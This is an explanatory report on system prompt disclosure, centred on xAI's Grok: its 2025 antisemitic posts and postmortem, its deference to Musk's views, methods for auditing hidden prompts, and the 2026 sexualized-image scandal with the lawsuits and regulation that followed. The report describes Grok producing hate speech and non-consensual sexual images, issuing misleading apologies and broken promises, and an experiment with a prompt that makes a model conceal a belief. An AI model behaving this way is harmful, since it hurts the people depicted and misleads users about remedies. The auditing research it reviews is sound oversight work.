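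xAI gave a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, which here means code that helps assemble what the model receives. The update unexpectedly appended a block of "deprecated", or retired, instructions. It was live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch page that reproduces xAI's statement, includes all 11 appended instructions. xAI said that its staff had run "multiple ablations and experiments" on the block and found three passages responsible.

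| | Outsiders' explanation | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording blamed | "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; match the tone of the post; reply "just like a human" and be engaging |
| Dates | Published 6 July, removed 8 July | Live from late on 7 July to the afternoon of 8 July |
| Could the public read it at the time? | Yes | No |
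| Evidence | The timing, and wording that fits the posts | Internal ablations, without figures |

The two lines about political correctness are different instructions from different places. After the postmortem, Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line xAI blamed was absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. He had blamed the wrong line for Grok's posts, as he had for GPT-4o's flattery in April, but this time the text he had read was also incomplete.

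The dates mostly support xAI's account. The published line had been up for more than a day before the hidden block was added, and the reports of Grok praising Hitler date from after the block went live. But over the weekend, before xAI published its edit, Grok had also repeated antisemitic stereotypes, claiming that Jewish executives "still dominate" the major film studios and influence what they produce. Those replies came at least 31 hours before the upstream change, so the postmortem can't explain them. The published lines might explain them if xAI had started using the lines before posting them.

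xAI called the appended block "deprecated" but didn't say when it had retired those lines. The block included the rule on skepticism toward mainstream authority, so at least part of it resembled the prompt xAI had published in May. If xAI had retired the rest before May, it had no reason to include those lines in the repository, which was wrong for only 16 hours. If xAI had still used them after it began publishing, the public record had been incomplete for longer.

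xAI also never explained what it thought of the line it had removed. It didn't list the line among the causes, and the line soon came back. Willison found it in Grok 4's prompt on 11 July. *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* also reports that xAI restored it after a brief absence, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says a mid-July update removed it. xAI keeps separate prompts for its chat assistant and its X bot, so these reports may concern different files.

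### Was the model part of the cause?

xAI wrote that the update was "independent of the underlying language model". The programmer Ian Bicking had already questioned that kind of explanation. In a comment that Willison quotes, Bicking called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, because a small change of this kind doesn't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Even if the prompt had set Grok off, Bicking argued, that would show that xAI took a much looser approach to safety.

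Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbots learn from unfiltered internet text and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce its toxic parts. On the day of the postmortem, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem by using the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the trained model underneath the chatbot.

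Musk's remark and xAI's statement could both be true, though they seem to conflict. xAI may have meant only that it hadn't changed the model that night. The prompt would then explain why Grok's behavior changed on 8 July, and the training would explain why three lines about tone were enough to make it praise Hitler. Bicking's comparison with other models is plausible, but he didn't present a test of it.

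A critic who looks only at the prompt will ask for better review of prompt changes. One who thinks Grok's training made it easy for a prompt to trigger antisemitic posts will also want to know what data xAI trained it on and how xAI tested the model. Developers usually report this in a model card, but xAI released Grok 4 that week without one.

The historian Angus Johnston also objected, calling the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a TechCrunch report. He said Grok had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges itself, with no earlier bigoted posts in the thread, and had continued even as several users argued with it. This is strong evidence against Musk's claim that users had manipulated the bot, but weaker evidence against xAI's postmortem, which gave two mechanisms. The first, that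 Grok copied the tone of hateful threads, can't explain a thread that wasn't hateful. The second, that Grok gave "unethical or controversial opinions" to be engaging, could apply to any thread.

### What xAI explained and what it left out

The July postmortem was much better than the one in May. xAI quoted the instructions, gave start and end times, and described how it had found the lines responsible. It also said it had deleted the block, removed the old code, replayed the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

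xAI gave no results from its ablations, however. Readers can't tell how often Grok produced hate speech with each line in place, or whether one line was enough. Even the exact wording is uncertain, because xAI quoted one instruction as "You tell like it is" in the full list and "You tell it like it is" among the causes.

In the postmortem, xAI also describes extensive testing before it connects a new model to the bot, and says that changes to the bot go through standard evaluations, but doesn't say whether this update did. In May, xAI had promised to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. By xAI's own account, staff noticed the problem on Tuesday morning, but the bot kept replying until after 3 p.m., a delay xAI didn't explain.

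### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4, the model that sometimes looked up Musk's views, the day after the antisemitic posts. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying $22.50 for a month's access and reproducing the behavior on the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. In the visible summary of its reasoning, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel".

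Grok didn't always behave this way. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments. AFP, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, found that Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions. On the New York mayoral election, it said that one of Zohran Mamdani's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision".

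Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, though an obvious suspicion was that xAI had told Grok to consult him. Willison guessed that when someone asked Grok for its opinion, it looked for Musk's because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that xAI hadn't intended this.

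xAI responded in two steps, which The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) dates. By 13 July, it had added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July it published the instruction to rely on independent analysis, along with an explanation close to Willison's guess.

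xAI made a second public edit to the prompt because Grok 4 was answering "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the previous week's incident. xAI wrote in the prompt that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" about Grok's identity and that Grok should avoid searching for the answer. Willison noticed that xAI later added the words "even when asked".

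This is the clearest case from 2024 to 2026 of a company visibly editing a prompt in response to behavior that outsiders observed. xAI described the behavior users had reported and published the new wording within four days of Willison's post. It helped that users could reproduce the fault with one short question and see Grok's searches. The prompt was useful because it contained no instruction that explained the behavior, so users could stop looking for a secret one and consider the model itself.

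The prompt edit worked around Grok's tendency to look up Musk's posts but didn't remove it. To check whether xAI had delivered the promised fix to the model, anyone could run Grok through the API with the same search tools but without the new prompt line, and see whether it still looked up Musk's posts.

### Testing a published line

Outsiders can run the same kind of ablation on any published instruction. The people who label the answers shouldn't know which version of the prompt produced them.

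According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Reporters used the API to ask the questions under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

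FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A version of Grok for businesses, which didn't have xAI's editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers. The test is good evidence that the published prompts changed Grok's politics, though not always in one direction. It compared whole prompts, so it can't show which line caused which change, and it couldn't include the block that xAI hadn't published.

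Testing one line takes more answers than people tend to expect. Suppose a tester writes 800 different posts of the sort Grok receives on X. Half of them, chosen at random, go to a prompt with the "politically incorrect" line and half to a prompt without it. Graders find a hostile stereotype in 24 of the 400 replies with the line (6%) and in 8 of the 400 without it (2%). The difference is 4 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is

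√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 400) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed difference, and is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The next table shows the same invented rates with different sample sizes.

| Replies per version | With the line | Without the line | 95% interval for the difference |
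|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1 | −3.6 to 11.6 points |
| 400 | 24 | 8 | 1.3 to 6.7 points |
| 1,600 | 96 | 32 | 2.6 to 5.4 points |

With 50 replies each, the tester can't rule out that the line does nothing or even helps, and the formula is only a rough guide for counts this small. With 400, the line very probably makes things worse, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Generating 20 replies to each of 20 posts would also produce 400 replies, but they would provide less information because replies to the same post tend to be similar.

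Rare failures are even harder to test for. If a tester sees no hostile replies in 400, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, a bot that posted 100,000 replies a day would publish 750 hostile ones daily.

Removing lines one at a time can also mislead. If either of two lines is enough to cause the behavior, removing only one won't stop it, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither line is responsible. A careful tester would try all eight combinations of keeping or removing the three passages that xAI blamed.

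The postmortem gave outsiders the text of the hidden block, which made a more interesting experiment possible. They could run Grok 3 with neither the block nor the published line, with only the line, with only the block, and with both. If hostile replies became common only when the block was present, xAI's explanation would look right. If the line alone produced many of them, xAI would have removed a real cause and failed to mention it. Running the same four prompts on another company's model would test Bicking's objection.

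Such a test would still only approximate what happened on X. The bot also read the surrounding thread, and its threads that day were full of people trying to provoke it. An API may also add its own instructions. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying it, and the model answered correctly, apparently because OpenAI had put the date in a hidden prompt. Text present in both versions doesn't invalidate a comparison, but it can change how much effect a line has.

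### Checking whether a published prompt is in use

An ablation measures what a prompt line does if the company uses it, but can't show whether the company uses it. To check that, a tester has to compare answers from the live product with answers produced under the published prompt.

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) proposes Prompt Detective, a statistical test for whether a model is using a given system prompt. The test is meant for companies that suspect someone has copied their secret prompt, but it works equally well for outsiders checking whether a company is using the prompt it published. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) explains the steps and applies the test to political and religious steering.

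The tester asks several questions many times each under both prompts. Software turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and averages the embeddings for each prompt. The tester then measures how similar the two averages are. They will never be identical, because a model words its answers differently each time. The tester therefore needs to know how much difference chance alone would produce.

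To find out, the tester pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups, and measures the similarity again. If the prompts have the same effect, the real grouping should look like any random one. Suppose the tester does this 1,000 times and only three random splits produce averages as far apart as the real ones. A gap that large would then occur only about 0.3% of the time if the prompts had the same effect, so the tester concludes that they differ.

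Kröger and Barkett tried the method on pairs of prompts, including some identical pairs as a control. In one experiment, the altered prompt made the model a believer in a particular religion. In another, it made the model a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention that belief. The questions were general and didn't refer to the theory.

| Experiment | Model | Changed prompts detected | False alarms |
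|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Real Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These are very good results. The last row matters most because it tests a real prompt, which is longer and more complicated than the ones the researchers wrote. But it is also the smallest experiment, and a method that made no errors in 50 trials could still be wrong about 6% of the time.

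The researchers controlled both prompts and kept the model fixed. Outside a laboratory, a new model, a different filter or fresh search results could also cause the test to detect a difference, and the test wouldn't show which of these had changed. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the prompts match, because a rule that applies only to questions about one politician may not affect the answers to five general questions.

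Kröger and Barkett used a 5% threshold, so running the test daily on an unchanged system would produce about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the test would then miss more real changes or require more answers.

The test would probably have detected the block that xAI added in July, because instructions to sound human, be engaging and leave out links would change answers on almost any subject. But somebody would have had to sample the bot during those 16 hours and compare its answers with a baseline from the days before. Even then, the test wouldn't have revealed the text of the new lines.

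Other researchers have studied the wider problem of checking what a company is running. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of outputs from a company's API with a sample from a reference copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues take one API answer to each question and rank it among many answers from a copy they run. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks should be spread evenly across many questions.

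Their method can expose a hidden system prompt as well as a swapped model. Its questions look ordinary, so it's harder for a dishonest company to recognize a test and route it to the version it claims to run. But the tester needs a full copy of the model, and xAI hadn't released the weights of Grok 3 or Grok 4 as of July 2025.

*You've Changed* (2025) avoids this requirement by comparing text collected from a service's API at different times and testing whether features of the language have shifted. It also suggests community-run "observatories" where developers share such samples. These would suit Grok because a shared archive might hold enough answers from the relevant Monday, while any single user is unlikely to have saved enough.

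### Publishing what the model receives

These tests are all substitutes for an accurate public record. Neumann and colleagues found in the research they reviewed that disclosure is less useful when prompts are edited frequently, because it is hard to reconstruct which version was active at a given moment. Leaked prompts don't solve this. *AISPA* warns that collections of leaks may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract and may lack the best-protected ones.

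After the July incident, Willison proposed that xAI's repository update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. He called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". Automatic updates would prevent delays and forgotten files, and critics could trust the repository's dates much more.

A system that copied only the official prompt file to GitHub might still have missed the lines that xAI blamed, even if the file was accurate, because upstream code had added those lines. To catch them, xAI would have had to record the prompt just before it reached the model, after all the upstream code had run. A program could then have compared that text with the last published version and published any new wording with the time it went live. Readers could have seen the 11 added instructions on Monday night instead of the following Saturday.

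Publishing the final text raises practical problems. It may include a user's name, saved memories or posts from X, which the program would have to leave out. Companies also test several versions at once, so each answer would need a version number that a user could look up. Most of the published material would be dull, so critics would need good diffs and alerts more than the full text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked prompts, found that they consist mainly of operating instructions and contain much less about values or refusals. A comparison with prompts that companies had published supported this finding.

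Even a complete log would come from the company, so a sceptic would still want to sample the product and compare the results with the log. But the log would make those tests easier to interpret. At present, an alarm could have almost any cause. If an alarm came on a day with no recorded change, the sceptic would have a specific question to ask the company.

There is no sign that xAI adopted Willison's proposal. When he compared Claude's prompts in April 2026, he described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products.

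## Grok's published safety instructions and the image scandal of January 2026

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok posted millions of sexualized images on X. Many were altered photographs of real people who had not consented, some of them minors. xAI's safety rules for Grok were on GitHub the whole time, and reporters and lawyers soon quoted them. xAI had blamed Grok's failures in 2025 on a change to the prompt, but this time it published no explanation of the cause.

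### Counting the images

xAI gave no figures, so outsiders counted what Grok had posted. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a woman in South Carolina, dates the opening of Grok's image feature to all X users to 24 December. Musk promoted it on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

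*Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an earlier estimate based on a single day. Two nonprofits, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), each examined a sample of 20,000 images.

| Count | Dates | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour estimate | 5 to 6 January | One researcher's analysis of images posted by Grok | About 6,700 sexualized images an hour |
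| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Sample of 20,000 images | About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models applied to 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, with some checked by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 65%, or 3 million, were sexualized, including about 23,000 images of children |

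The counts agree fairly well on scale. The New York Times figure works out to about 8,300 images an hour, not far from the 24-hour estimate. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted people in swimwear as sexualized. None of the counts could measure consent directly.

CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled up to all the images Grok had posted, which gave the estimate of 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the estimate as a minimum and describes "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Child sexual abuse images are a narrower legal category than CCDH's sexualized images of children, so the number of unlawful images could be lower. Lieff Cabraser and Baehr-Jones Law's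 *Class Action Complaint* (2026) gives the sample size as 200,000, which must be a mistake, because 101 images in a sample that large would imply only about 2,300 in total.

All four counts cover X, where Grok's images were public. Much less is known about Grok's app and website, where users could make images privately. Lawyers at Lieff Cabraser cite a researcher who reviewed 800 archived links from Grok's image tool and thought that slightly under 10% contained child sexual abuse material. Archived links aren't a random sample, so that rate can't be applied to everything made in the app.

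### The rules on GitHub

In early January, Ars Technica looked up Grok's safety rules in xAI's repository and found that the company hadn't changed them for two months. Because the rules were published, the reporters didn't have to rely on a leak or on a chatbot's description of its own instructions.

xAI's rules required Grok to refuse requests that showed "clear intent" to do something on a list of prohibited activities. The first was creating or distributing child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions. If a request was ambiguous, Grok was to "assume good intent" and not assume the worst without evidence. As an example, xAI wrote that the words "teenage" or "girl" did "not necessarily imply underage".

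An AI safety researcher told Ars Technica that this made Grok less likely to refuse. Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argued similarly that a model given the example may not apply the ban on abuse material to a request containing either word. Salvaggio also thought that mentioning the words at all might draw the model's attention to them. The first effect is quite plausible and the second is speculative, but Salvaggio didn't test either.

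The rule is defensible for a chatbot that only writes text. People often call grown women girls, some teenagers are 18 or 19, and a parent with a question about a teenage daughter's health should get an answer. But wrongly agreeing to alter a photograph can put a sexualized image of a child in public, where others can copy it, which is far worse than wrongly denying someone a picture. An image tool should therefore assume that a person whose age is unclear may be a minor. This objection to the rule holds even if the rule never caused a harmful image.

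The example about age has received most of the attention, but by CCDH's figures children appeared in fewer than 1% of the sexualized images. Grok's rules didn't clearly address the rest. *Safety Instructions*, a copy of a Grok 4 prompt posted by the GitHub user pre63, lists 12 prohibited activities, from abuse material to cyberattacks. None of them covers sexual images of real adults made without their consent. xAI also told Grok not to "enforce additional content policies" and said there were no restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content". An altered photograph of a real woman is hardly fictional, so xAI hadn't clearly permitted such images, but it hadn't told Grok to refuse them either.

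In mid-January, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. The published list prohibited only the first of these. Anyone could compare the two texts and ask xAI to explain the difference, without having to prove what had caused any particular image.

### Did the rules reach the image tool?

The published rules were instructions to a language model. xAI could also have stopped such images by screening users' requests, training the image model not to produce them, or filtering the finished images.

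Salvaggio writes that the line about "teenage" and "girl" applied "when generating images", but the line doesn't mention images. In pre63's copy, the other example under the same heading is about AI-generated invoices.

That copy gives some support to both sides. Soon after the safety rules, xAI tells Grok that it can edit images if the user instructs it to, which suggests that the same model received both the rules and the edit requests. But the copy's long list of tools includes none for making or editing images, so another system may have handled them. xAI also tells Grok to ask for confirmation before generating an image, which is hard to reconcile with a bot that was posting hundreds of thousands of them a day. The copy appears to come from the chat assistant, and the bot on X may well have had different instructions.

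The published rules were the same in early December as in early January, yet the number of images Grok produced rose about fourteenfold after 31 December. On 8 January, X restricted image creation to paying users, and the number fell sharply. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account on the platform to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of women in one-piece swimsuits. The public file did not change at any point, so xAI either made these changes outside the prompt or edited the prompt without publishing the edit.

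The rules therefore don't explain why the flood of images began or shrank, though they may help explain why Grok so rarely refused in between. A working filter on finished images would have mattered more than any wording of the rules, because it would have caught what the language model let through. Salvaggio points out that Grok's software already recognized some images as sexual and hid them behind a click. xAI could have used the same detection to block them.

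Outsiders can't lawfully test the line's effect by removing it and comparing the images, because making sexual images of identifiable children is a crime. They could lawfully leave the image tool disconnected and measure only whether the language model agrees to a request with and without the line. Even then, only xAI could say whether Grok's bot on X used the line.

### The apology that Grok generated

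Around 30 December, Grok's account posted a statement of deep regret for sharing a sexualized image of two girls two days earlier. The post called this "a failure in safeguards" and added that xAI was reviewing the matter. News organizations quoted the post as an apology. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write it. Ars Technica could not reach xAI and found no official acknowledgement on xAI's, X's safety team's or Musk's accounts.

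The apology had some value as evidence because it referred to a particular image on a particular date, which others could look for. But Grok had no known access to xAI's internal decisions, so readers couldn't rely on its statement about a review. A different prompt might have produced a defiant post instead.

Grok sometimes repeated what an xAI employee had said, which made it harder to tell its posts from company statements. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that one of Grok's posts echoed Parsa Tajik, a member of xAI's technical staff, who had told a user on 1 January that the team was "looking into further tightening" its guardrails. In those first days, Tajik's reply was the closest thing to a statement from xAI.

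A chatbot's promises are also unreliable. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing over images of herself, told PBS that Grok had confirmed she didn't consent and said it would stop producing them. It then produced more images, and more explicit ones. A user could easily mistake such a reply for a remedy, although nobody with the power to provide one had agreed to do so.

Lieff Cabraser's lawyers cite Grok's posts in their complaint as an "acknowledgement" of what it had done. xAI can reasonably reply that the posts are generated text, not company statements, but that argument is awkward for a firm that gave Grok an official account and let it answer the public there.

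### Blaming users

X's safety team made its first statement on Saturday 3 January. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), the team did not apologize for how Grok worked. It warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded such content.

When X restricted the feature to paying users five days later, Grok's replies invited everyone else to subscribe. Lawyers at Berger Montague call this monetizing the abuse and cite an estimate that Grok was still producing 1,500 such images an hour on 9 January. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify, which may deter some of them, but it is a strange first remedy for images that X said it did not tolerate. The mid-January restriction was more substantial, but it didn't cover Grok's app or website.

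On 14 January, Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. This did not refute the counts, since CCDH had reported sexualized images of children, which need not be naked. Musk added that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might occasionally produce something unexpected, and that the company would fix any such bug immediately. Deepfake Watch found almost the same argument in a lawsuit that the company later brought against a user.

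Users who asked for these images bear responsibility for them, but "hacking" is a poor description of what happened. Grok was carrying out millions of requests through a feature xAI had just opened to everyone. Anyone could get these images by asking, which was a failure of design.

A postmortem could have identified the model and prompt that handled the requests, when staff noticed the problem, what xAI had tested before 24 December, and why it took until 8 January to restrict the feature. Within four days of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI had published the lines it blamed for them. This time, much of what outsiders learned came from leaks. Vergnolle cites internal documents obtained by The Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The safety rules had been public for over two months when PBS asked Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford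 researcher, how the images had got past Grok's safety systems, but she said she had no visibility into those systems.

### How lawyers used the prompts

The two groups of lawyers quote different files. Berger Montague, filing on 23 January, relied on the prompt for Grok 4.1, in which xAI wrote that "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". Readers can compare this with the earlier rule for Grok 4 only because both files are public. The earlier rule applied to fictional content, and the newer one omits the word "fictional", so xAI appears to have widened the permission in November 2025, weeks before the images.

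The lawyers overstate what this line shows when they conclude that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make any adult sexual content a user requested. The line begins with a condition that allows for restrictions elsewhere in the prompt, and the lawyers left out an earlier part of the policy. Their point that the safety rules did not direct Grok to avoid sexual deepfakes of women is better supported.

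The lawyers also compare xAI with Google and OpenAI, whose prompts reportedly forbid such images. Those companies don't publish their prompts, so the lawyers had to rely on reports. xAI had published the evidence used against it, and a rival with an equally bad rule might have avoided the comparison by keeping the rule secret.

Lieff Cabraser filed suit on 16 March for three girls and young women in Tennessee, and quoted the line about "teenage" and "girl" as proof of permissiveness. In announcing the suit, the firm said the prompt was configured to assume "good intent" when users mentioned those words. That summary omits xAI's phrase about evidence and its ban on abuse material. The complaint mentions the ban, but the lawyers argue that it was bound to fail because a model that can make sexual images of adults can't be kept from making them of children. If they are right, the mistake was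 to allow sexual images at all, and the line about good intent hardly matters.

The prompt is also only loosely connected to these plaintiffs. The lawyers say the person who made the images used another company's app, built on Grok. xAI's published prompts are for its own chat assistant and its bot on X, so the other company's app may not have used them. An amended complaint adds two plaintiffs whose family photographs someone altered with Grok's own app, which is closer to what the published prompts cover. It also adds a second defendant, Stability AI, over its own image models.

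No court is known to have decided what the published rules prove, and the reported rulings so far concern procedure. On 30 July a federal judge allowed a group of women suing xAI to remain anonymous, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The company has also asked to pause a proposed class action while it tries to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

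### What regulators did

India's IT ministry acted first, giving X 72 hours on 2 January to report what it was doing about the images. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January and soon sent xAI a demand to stop. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

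None of these authorities is known to have relied on the published instructions. The EU case, at least, may not depend on them. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had filed under the Act and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If X had a duty to assess Grok and didn't, the Commission can establish a breach without showing which line of a prompt, if any, produced an image. X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle answers that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, and that the duty applies in both cases.

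Eleven months after the images, the main European proceedings had produced no announced penalty. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October. The Commission's case had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the ones they have. The €120 million fine that X is contesting in court, with support from the US government, was for earlier breaches, including X's misleading blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

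### The repository since November 2025

xAI is now called SpaceXAI. Its prompt repository is still online, but SpaceXAI's GitHub page gives the date of the last update as 18 November 2025, before the scandal began. The lawsuits therefore can't be why the updates stopped, though they may be a reason the company hasn't resumed them. It hasn't abandoned GitHub, since it updated other projects there in September 2026.

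The newest prompts the lawyers found were for Grok 4.1. The company has released several models since, including Grok 4.5 in July 2026, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as its first release since going public. The published line about "teenage" and "girl" has not changed, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is still in use. xAI's public files were five months old by April 2026, when Willison credited only Anthropic with publishing its chat prompts.

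People continued to use the repository to object, and in September 2026 it had 66 open issues and 27 open pull requests. Open issues may have received replies, but if the company had accepted any proposed edit after 18 November, the files would have changed.

SpaceXAI still publishes documents that the law requires. The EU obliges developers of general-purpose models to summarize their training data, and SpaceXAI revised its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) on 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 went on sale in the EU. By then, the record of Grok's prompts that SpaceXAI publishes voluntarily was almost nine months out of date.

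## Disclosure to regulators, government buyers and outside assessors

xAI stopped updating Grok's public prompts in November 2025, but it had already agreed to show its prompts to a regulator. That summer it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits companies to giving system prompts to the European Commission. US agencies can also ask for a prompt before they buy a model, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine internal material. These readers see more than an ordinary critic does, but only some of them can make a company change anything, and much of what they read stays private.

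### The system prompt in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models, whose failures could cause very large-scale harm. A company can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it meets these duties. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories of the safety chapter must send a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

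The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, quotes the part of Measure 7.1 that covers intended behavior. In that report, the company must state the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. It must also provide the system prompt. The AI Office therefore gets both a prompt and a standard to judge it by. Outsiders rarely have both. OpenAI, for example, publishes its Model Spec but not ChatGPT's prompt.

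The public doesn't receive the report. Signatories only have to publish a summary when people need one to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

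Measure 7.1 refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, but a company may run the same model with different prompts on its website, in its app and in a coding tool. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the research organization GovAI, argues that signatories must give the AI Office the prompts for all of their own systems that use the model, because the Office needs them to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. A company could answer that the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is expressly about models and not the AI systems built from them. GovAI's reading still seems better, because in the same passage signatories accept that they should consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it.

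GovAI's report also suggests catching false filings by checking whether the submitted prompts are largely inconsistent with ones that third parties have extracted. This check would work best for text that stays in place for months, and would probably have missed the instructions that xAI's code added to Grok's prompt for 16 hours in July 2025. A filing made before a model's release also won't include later edits, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night change to ChatGPT's prompt, unless the company updates the filing.

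The AI Office may not care about the same lines of a system prompt as a user does. It reads the prompt to assess dangers such as help with bomb-making or a model escaping its developer's control, so a rule that makes a chatbot evasive about an election could be in the file for years without any official objecting.

The Act's rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, require access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to breaches of the Act, not the Code, so a signatory that withholds a prompt mainly loses its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act.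 A business that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the developer, but it would have to do so without seeing the Model Report. The Commission is not known to have used its powers over a system prompt.

### The US order on ideological bias

US federal agencies have a different reason to read system prompts. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, restricts them to buying language models developed under two principles. Models must be truthful and must be neutral tools that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

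Trump justified the order partly by citing Gemini's images of people, without naming Google. He wrote that "one major AI model" had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. That goes further than Google's explanation that its tuning had overlooked some kinds of requests.

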